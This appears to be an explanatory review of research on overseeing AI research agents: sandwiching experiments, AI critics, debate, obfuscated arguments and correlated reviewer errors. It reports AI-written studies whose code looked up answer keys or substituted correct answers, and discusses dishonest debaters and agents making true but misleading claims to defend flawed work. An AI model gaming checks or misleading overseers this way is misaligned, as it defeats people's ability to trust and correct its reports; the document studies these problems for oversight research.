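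Conversation length made no difference on the story questions. Answering these is more like judging a work log than answering the exam questions is, because participants had the evidence in front of them, had too little time to read it all, and needed no special training to understand it. A participant who asked for a quotation and found it in the story was doing much the same as a manager who asks an audit agent where the 74% comes from and then opens the output file. The story result is therefore encouraging evidence that non-experts can check a report against its record. The exam questions are closer to judging whether the agent should have chosen a setting by its test score, and the gain on those questions may have come entirely from what participants already knew.

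### Harder questions and a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on 75% of them, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

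| | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| People before using the model | 55% |
| After a conversation with the model | 69% |
| After reading arguments for both answers and a conversation | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| People who read the model's answer and searched the web | 74% |
| The same, with a list of research questions from the model | 73% |
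| People who only searched the web | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

#### Questioning the model

In the first experiment, 192 people in the United Kingdom each answered four questions, one on each subject. They estimated the probability of each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then revised their estimates. They could not use the web, but their instructions included the methods that Bowman's participants had found useful. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, a one-round version of debate.

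Participants did not beat the model, and those who had not read both arguments did significantly worse than it. Each participant faced exactly one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases (38%). In 20 of the 72, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had noticed a contradiction in its replies, worked out the answer from them, or both.

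So some lay people caught errors in subjects they didn't know. But the overall score implies that they also rejected, or ended up undecided about, roughly 100 of the 576 answers that the model had got right. Their hit rate was 38% and their false-alarm rate about 18%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. Their doubts picked out wrong answers better than chance, but acting on them lost more right answers than it gained, because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones.

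Reading both arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. They also doubt that looking for contradictions will keep working, since a more capable model could be wrong without contradicting itself or could deliberately hide its errors.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. The best imitation scored 84.9%, which they suggest was because the model had more chances to correct itself. But this was the highest of 192 scores, each with a standard error of about five points, so luck alone could explain it. The complaint sorter's best setting looked good for the same reason.

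#### Searching the web

The second experiment gave people far more time and let them do research online. The 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well in a shorter trial, and each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, revised the estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer. All earned $17.50 per question, and a later group earned another $15 for each right answer.

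The participants scored 73% to 74% after a total of about 1,700 hours of research. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. The lists of research questions did not help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in the group that earned a bonus for being right. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants were still using some judgment. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. A participant who found support for one claim in the model's explanation may have taken it as support for the conclusion.

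A manager reading a work log has many chances to make this mistake. Each time they confirm a figure in the output file, they may become more certain of a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. Online sources on surgery or Lojban can mislead a beginner, and would then raise confidence in a wrong answer even in someone with no prior opinion. Comparing participants with people who had never seen the model's answer would help separate the two causes. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten such people, but outside the randomised experiment, and ten is too few for firm conclusions.

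Those ten scored 73% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer apparently moved people's scores closer to the model's own accuracy, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. If a company shows every overseer the agent's report first, the few who would have found a flaw on their own may miss it.

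Other research on people and AI working together has found similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding people typically lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI.

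*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the version of the study published at the AI conference AAAI, limits the negative findings to the simple methods and settings tested. Both models are also long out of date. But a stronger model makes the overseer's task harder, because it leaves fewer errors to find and more right answers to reject by mistake.

### When models overtake the experts

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, shows how large the gap between experts and other capable people can be. Experts with doctoral training in the subject scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% even with web access, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 34%.

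Models have since passed both groups. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. Vals AI explains in *GPQA Diamond* that it has stopped running the test on new models because so many score near the top. The same page lists GPT-3.5, the model in Recchia's first experiment, at 31%.

The human scores are for the full set of questions, while the models' scores are for the Diamond questions, which expert checkers answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. The scores are therefore not directly comparable, but the lead over non-experts is so large that the difference in questions hardly matters. A non-expert who knew 12% of the answers and deferred to GPT-6 Astra on the others would score less than half a percentage point higher than the model alone.

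Sandwiching experiments rely on experts to grade the model, and experts can't do this reliably if the model is more accurate than they are. Suppose an expert who is right 65% of the time grades a model that is right 96.3% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the model about 93% of the time. An expert who counted every disagreement as the model's mistake would therefore mostly be marking it down for correct answers.

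An answer key stays useful longer than an individual expert's judgment because its writers had time to prepare it and others could check it. But keys contain errors too. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), specialists reviewed the 198 Diamond questions and disagreed with the original answers on seven. GPT-6 Astra's answers also differ from the key on about seven questions. These may not be the same seven, but at this level a lost point could be due to an error in either the model's answer or the key.

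Researchers can still run sandwiching experiments with weaker models, or in fields where experts outperform the models. Open-ended research was one such field in November 2026, when no model in Hong's tests met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Experts can therefore still grade overseers of automated researchers, at least on the questions of judgment that those agents handle worst. That may not last, so it would be sensible to run the experiments soon.

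### Solutions with known flaws

Experimenters can also do without a superior grader by starting with work whose flaws they already know. *FindTheFlaws* collects sound and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts have described or marked many of the errors.

For the GPQA questions, a model drafted flawed solutions, and experts made the flaws in most of the drafts subtler. Seventeen of the 20 experts had a doctorate in a relevant field. The experts were told to write errors that could fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the web, and to make one step clearly the first mistake. For law, surgery and Lojban, experts instead judged each sentence of arguments written by older models. In surgery, the two reviewers disagreed about 479 of 2,383 sentences, and Recchia and colleagues left those out of the tests.

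The researchers used the collection to test whether experts who rejected a solution had found the actual error. These experts had not set the answers. A Claude model judged whether each expert's description of the error matched the known flaw.

| Material | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flaws correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 7% | 60% |
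| Sentences about law | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery (vote of three clinicians) | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 1% | 87% |

The medical questions were especially hard because Recchia and colleagues mostly chose ones that GPT-4 got wrong. In law, the expert flagged 82% of the flawed sentences but correctly described the flaw in only 59%. Some of the difference may come from how the Claude model compared the descriptions. The rest would be cases where the expert was right to object but gave the wrong reason, which would count as successes in a tally of accepted and rejected solutions.

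Programmers did worst with arguments that reached the right verdict about a program by faulty reasoning, correctly describing the fault in only 26% of them. This matters for research, where a correct result can come from a method that will fail next time. In the fruit-fly task that Passi and Singh observed, for example, the agent got an acceptable answer from a single fly.

By 2025, the best models matched or beat the experts on most of the collection, with Lojban the clearest exception. The flawed solutions remain useful no matter how good the model is, because the experimenters know where the errors are. But the collection can include only flaws that experts wrote or recognised, and Recchia and colleagues warn that these may differ from the errors of a model that is trying to deceive. They tested experts and models but not lay people, so their study was not a sandwiching experiment, though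 the collection could be used in one.

### From exam questions to work logs

Someone answering a multiple-choice question knows that one of the options is right, so if they correctly reject the model's answer to a two-option question, they have found the right one. A work log gives only one conclusion, and an overseer who rejects it still doesn't know what the agent should have done or what the true result is. The manager can't answer from memory either, because nobody knew the complaint sorter's real accuracy before the experiment.

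Deferring to the model produces different results on an exam than in overseeing research. On an exam, a person who knows 40% of the answers can score higher than the model alone by deferring to it on the rest. Few overseers know any of a new experiment's results in advance, but they may know how to check parts of the work.

A log is easier to judge than an exam question in one way, because it contains evidence that the agent did not write. Recchia's participants had to look for evidence in legal and medical sources they barely understood. But flawed logs may be much rarer than wrong answers were in that experiment, where one answer in four was wrong.

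An experiment on work logs would need reviewers who are lay people, scientists from other fields, and specialists in the field of the research. Queen and colleagues gave reviewers a real log with planted errors, but all eight reviewers were machine learning researchers. The new experiment would use logs from real automated researchers. Half the logs would be sound, and each of the others would contain one serious flaw: a report that contradicts the record, an undisclosed step, a bad design, or a conclusion the experiments are too weak to support.

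Where possible, the experimenters should confirm the flaw with a new experiment, such as scoring the complaint sorter on several thousand new complaints, so that the grade does not depend on an expert's opinion.

Reviewers would accept or reject each log, state their confidence, and point to the step they thought was wrong. They would get no feedback until the end, since real overseers rarely learn whether their judgments were right. Some would read the agent's report first, and others would record a judgment from the log before seeing the report. This would test whether the report affects reviewers the way GPT-4's answers affected Recchia's freelancers. The experimenters would then compare hit rates and false-alarm rates for each kind of flaw, and compare the reviewers' decisions with accepting every log.

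An experiment like this would be expensive but possible. Estimating a hit rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 judgments. Testing four kinds of flaw with three groups would therefore take 1,200 judgments of flawed logs, and an equal number of sound logs would bring the total to 2,400. At 1.25 to 2.5 hours per log, the pace of the annotators for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reviewers would need 3,000 to 6,000 hours, about two to four times as long as Recchia's freelancers spent on their web research.

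Making half the logs flawed reduces the number of reviews needed, but it would probably make the reviewers look better than they would be at work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If only 5% of the logs were flawed, getting the same number of judgments on flawed work would take 24,000 reviews. A compromise that needs fewer reviews would be to run the main experiment with half the logs flawed, then give a smaller group a long series of mostly sound logs to see how far their hit rate falls.

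## Can AI critics, debate or smaller checks make up for missing expertise?

An overseer who would never find a flaw alone may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out. If the manager who ordered the complaint sorter learns that the agent used the same complaints to choose a setting and to measure the sorter's accuracy, they can ask for a new measurement. Researchers have tried three ways of giving overseers this kind of help. An AI model called a critic can list flaws for a person to check. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers. A model can also split a large claim into steps that each take little knowledge to check.

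### Critics that list flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and others, 2022) reports an early test of AI critics. Paid labellers looked for flaws in AI-written answers, with or without criticisms from a model. With the criticisms, they found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, and rated the answers lower. They edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms that they used.

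*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that AI critics trained to find bugs in computer code caught more of them than contractors paid to review code, but also invented some. Contractors who worked with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, presumably because they could read the code and see that some objections were wrong, which a lay overseer can't do.

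Critics have improved since then. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals on whether each was correct, important and backed by evidence. On all three measures combined, a reviewing agent that ran on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. But the rating took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, an expert would need almost two hours to assess a dozen criticisms, and an overseer without training may not be able to assess them at all.

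Critics also influence where people look. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 take many of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. Among human reviewers for one leading conference, the share of criticisms taken from the appendix recently rose from 8.4% to 27.6%. If reviewers are copying from AI reviews, as the timing suggests, even trained people let a critic decide which parts of a paper deserve attention.

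### Evidence helps more than verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested what kind of AI help lay people can use. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, online workers with no particular fact-checking skill judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

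The checker was right about 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for unaided workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore focused on those sentences and showed different parts of the checker's output to separate groups of about 72 people each.

The only help that raised accuracy was showing workers search results and quotations without the checker's reasoning or verdict. Their accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for workers without help. They did better than unaided workers when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict scored about 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

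By a later round, the same pool of workers had become better at the task, and quotations no longer gave them a significant benefit. Showing them the checker's full output, with verdicts and confidence levels, now lowered their accuracy.

These results suggest that a critic of work logs is more useful when it points to a line in the log than when it says whether the research is sound. A quotation from a reliable web page can settle a simple factual question for any reader, but quotations help less when the reader lacks the background to interpret them. For example, a critic could quote the agent's sentence about the best test score, and the manager might still see nothing wrong with it.

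### Critics that run the code

A critic can also turn its objection into a test. Maier (2026) describes the largest trial of this approach in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led the study, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

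Referees that only read the text were poor at telling broken drafts from corrected ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions described the limitation. If those objections count as false alarms, the hit rate was 69% and the false-alarm rate 63%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.17, barely better than guessing.

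The journal's agent editor, which read the code, did better. While the referees were unavailable, it examined three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One study's program looked up the answer key, another's instructions gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A lay reader could understand any of these problems once the editor had explained it.

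Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%) and minor ones in 24 of 120 (20%), so the labels were only a rough guide to which criticisms mattered. The tests identified the ones that did, which a lay overseer could not have done by reading the criticisms.

Running code does not show whether a result has been interpreted correctly. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented the lack of significance as proof that no effect existed. An agent that made the same mistake could run the right test and still draw the wrong conclusion.

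Judging a design is also hard for models that can't test it. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) collected 1,858 pairs of experiment plans for *Tampered ML*. One plan in each pair came from a published machine learning paper. The other was the same plan with a flaw added that undermined the experiment, such as a second difference between the groups being compared or the use of test data. The typical change affected 2% of the text.

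Models had to pick the sounder plan twice, with the plans' order reversed the second time, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of pairs. That figure probably understates its ability, because the researchers had removed many easy pairs and estimate that 14% of the rest are invalid. Newer models may do better.

The reasons for the mistakes matter more here than the score. Models sometimes preferred the flawed plan because it was more specific, more conventional or more open about what it did. One model excused an information leak because the plan disclosed it. The complaint-sorter agent also disclosed its choice, so a critic with this weakness could praise the sentence that reveals the flaw.

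### Why debate might favour the truth

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. A debater defending a false claim has to keep the whole argument consistent, while the opponent needs to expose only one false step. The judge then has to assess only that step, not the entire subject.

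In a debate about the complaint sorter, one model would defend the 74% score. The other would point out that this is the highest of twelve scores on the same complaints. That would give the manager a reason to be suspicious that the log alone did not provide. But they might not act on it. In one of the mock-jury experiments, criticism from an opposing expert made only a marginal difference.

Much of the early evidence on debate comes from experiments in which judges answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. In two such studies, by Julian Michael and others (2023) and Akbir Khan and others (2024), judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this advantage weakens when judges can read the passage themselves.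 Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters finding the relevant evidence.

Lacking expertise is a different problem from lacking a text. When a debater quotes a line from a story the judge hasn't read, most people can understand the line, and it may settle the question. The manager already has the complete log, including the decisive sentence, but doesn't know why that sentence matters. A debater can explain why, but the manager then has to assess the explanation too, and the opponent will dispute it.

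### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject about which people already had strong opinions. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, decided whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. The correct answers came from scientific papers.

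The judges gave a first answer, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. They could question the models, which had reference sources to cite. In consultancy, the model argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was wrong about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
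| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both judges with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream group but not statistically significant for the sceptics. The mainstream group also abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

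How much this favours debate depends on how often a single adviser would be wrong. The published figures imply that judges chose the right answer in about 84% of consultancies when the consultant argued for it, and in 37% when the consultant argued against it. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time and judges had reacted the same way, they would have scored about 79%, compared with 70.1% after debate. The two methods would have scored the same if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time.

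Debate therefore looks most useful as protection against an AI system that is often wrong or tries to mislead. If the agent is usually right, listening to both sides could introduce more errors than it prevents. But that comparison is about average accuracy, and the overseer's main task is to catch the rare cases where the agent is wrong.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that most people know little about, which put participants closer to the position of a lay overseer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns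 of up to 100 words each. The five experiments used 507 decisions by people without expertise in the subjects.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

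The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but there were only two options, so guessing would give 50%. The low starting point was partly due to the design. Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic, and wrote the false statements to fit the false beliefs. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed would tend to choose a statement that implied the same. Part of the improvement may be a drift towards 50%, which would happen if judges who had guessed wrongly guessed again.

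Going by the percentages, 92 people judged the first kind of debate. With so few judges, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point lead over consultancy could easily be due to chance. Combining these judges with the people who read a debate before a group discussion gives stronger evidence. In that larger sample, 61.3% of judgments were right after the debate.

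Confidence also helped predict accuracy. In the combined sample, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. An organisation could use confidence to decide which cases to send to an expert, but one in four of the confident judgments would still be wrong.

#### Voting among judges

Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results by grouping judgments they had already collected. The improvement is about what we would expect from independent judges, since if three are each right 61% of the time, their majority is right about 66% of the time. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% afterwards.

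Voting amplifies whatever the majority tends to believe, including its mistakes. If each of three lay reviewers has only a 30% chance of recognising a flaw in a work log, the chance that at least two recognise it is 22%, so a majority vote would let the flaw pass more often than a single reviewer would. Weighting votes by confidence helps only if the reviewers who see the flaw are more confident than those who don't.

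### The judge has to check the critic

Debate did not help everyone. Jain and colleagues tested a one-round debate as one form of assistance, and it did not improve people's fact-checking. The debate did not help when the checker was right or hurt when the checker was wrong, so people may have ignored it. Results also varied among AI judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

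Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation, based on experiments in which weaker AI models judged stronger ones on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. The judge could see the full problem and solution throughout. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

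The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution far less often after the critic had given its assessment. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part.

If the same conditions apply to people, a lay overseer will have little trouble finding a critic that knows more than they do. The second condition is harder to meet. If a critic gives an input on which a program fails, anyone can check by running the program, but the overseer may have to take the critic's word that a comparison is unfair.

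A full debate may also be unnecessary. Almost all the benefit that Elasky and colleagues measured came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds neither helped nor hurt. An overseer could get most of that benefit by asking one capable critic for its main objection and a way to test it.

### Splitting a claim into smaller checks

An overseer who can't judge a conclusion may be able to judge each step that leads to it. The question of whether 74% is a fair estimate of the complaint sorter's accuracy breaks down into four smaller ones.

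| Question | How the manager can check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which complaints did the agent use to score the twelve versions? | Find the file name in the script | The 500 test complaints |
| Did it use those scores to choose a version? | Read the reasoning text | Yes |
| Is the reported 74% one of those scores? | Compare the report with the output file | Yes, the seventh |
| Does the best of twelve scores tend to be too high? | Ask for a simulation | Yes, by about three points if all twelve versions are equally good |

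For the last question, an agent could simulate the scores of twelve equally accurate programs a thousand times and record the best score each time. The manager would see that the best score is usually higher than the programs' true accuracy, and would find the flaw without studying machine learning.

But someone who already knew about the flaw had to write those questions. An agent defending its own work could instead ask whether it kept the test complaints out of the training data, whether version 7 scored 74.0%, and whether every other version scored lower. The manager could confirm that the answer to all three is yes, but it still doesn't follow that the program will sort 74% of new complaints correctly.

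*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this tactic in experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater would make only true claims that together gave a false impression. The remedy was to let the opponent ask whether the answers given so far support the conclusion. In the complaint-sorter case, that question takes more knowledge to answer than any of the others. Even if a good opponent raised it, the manager would need something like the simulation to answer it.

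### When no single step looks wrong

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they could not fix, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't show the judge which step is wrong.

Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A mathematical test shows that it has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number.

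Barnes and Christiano didn't expect that example to defeat debate, because a judge could see that one side had set an unusually hard problem. They were more worried by ordinary physics questions, such as how a ball on a string moves. For every physics question they studied, they could construct a false argument that looked much like an honest one.

Checking some of the steps does not help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as they would if every step were correct.

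Long arguments are hard to judge even when they are honest. Suppose a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps. If the judge is 99% sure of each step, the chance that all 30 are right is 74%, and at 96% it falls to 29%. A lay judge would rarely have good reason to be 99% sure of a technical step.

Experts often can't turn their reasons into a short argument for beginners, because they rely on concepts that take years to learn and on a sense of what usually works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the equivalent problem for AI systems, where an argument short enough for a model to produce may become impossibly long when every step has to be simple enough for a person to follow.

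An automated researcher's conclusion can depend on hundreds of choices about data, code and analysis. A critic might have good reason to judge a result too good to be true without being able to identify which choice caused it. If the automated researcher replies that it has checked every step, the overseer has two conflicting claims about whether there is probably an error somewhere.

One response is to accept only arguments that are short enough to check completely, or that would still hold despite several mistakes. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions can't be justified this way. For some research, though, a new experiment can replace a long argument. If the complaint sorter gets 74% of several thousand new complaints right, it no longer matters much which of the agent's earlier choices were sound.

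AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has published work on another response, prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, so it doesn't have to locate the mistake. The prover can then challenge those estimates. The work includes a mathematical argument that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one, but only if the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. This argument is about idealised debaters and does not establish how well lay judges would do.

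### Judging the helper

With any of these methods, the overseer has to decide whether to believe the helper. Judging a criticism may be easier than judging the work itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates, on school mathematics questions that were too hard for most of them.

On their own, participants got 43.8% right. After reading two solutions by a large Qwen model, they got 68.8% right, and after also reading two AI critiques of those solutions, 70.3%. The model alone scored 63.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from seeing the model's solutions, and much of it could have come from deferring to the model. Critiques helped more on English questions with a smaller model, where they raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.2%. In both cases, adding another layer of criticism lowered accuracy slightly.

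A bigger worry is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the automated researcher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities increase. AI reviewers would then become less independent as people came to rely on them more.

The evidence is mixed on whether using a critic from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to share errors on multiple-choice questions. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged which of two answers was better, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

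Even a varied panel of AI reviewers can miss many weaknesses. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and others, in which eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 machine learning papers. Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. The panel's ratings were worth about as much as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with people, not accuracy.

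Human overseers who share an AI critic may judge less independently. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people who worked from the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper can't establish a pattern, but a manager who saw four similar ratings might mistake them for four independent opinions.

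Suppose that 50 of 1,000 logs are flawed, and that in tests a critic catches 80% of flawed logs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If it did as well on real logs, it would miss 10 flawed logs, and 1.2% of the logs it passed would be flawed, compared with 5% of all logs. But suppose that half the flawed logs involve practices that the critic, like the researcher, considers sound. If it caught none of these and 80% of the rest, it would miss 30 flawed logs, and 3.4% of the logs it passed would be flawed.

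Planting errors in logs may not expose this weakness, because whoever plants an error has to know that it is one. A better test would use flaws that experts or later experiments have found in the agent's own past work. An overseer could then see how often the critic had missed them.
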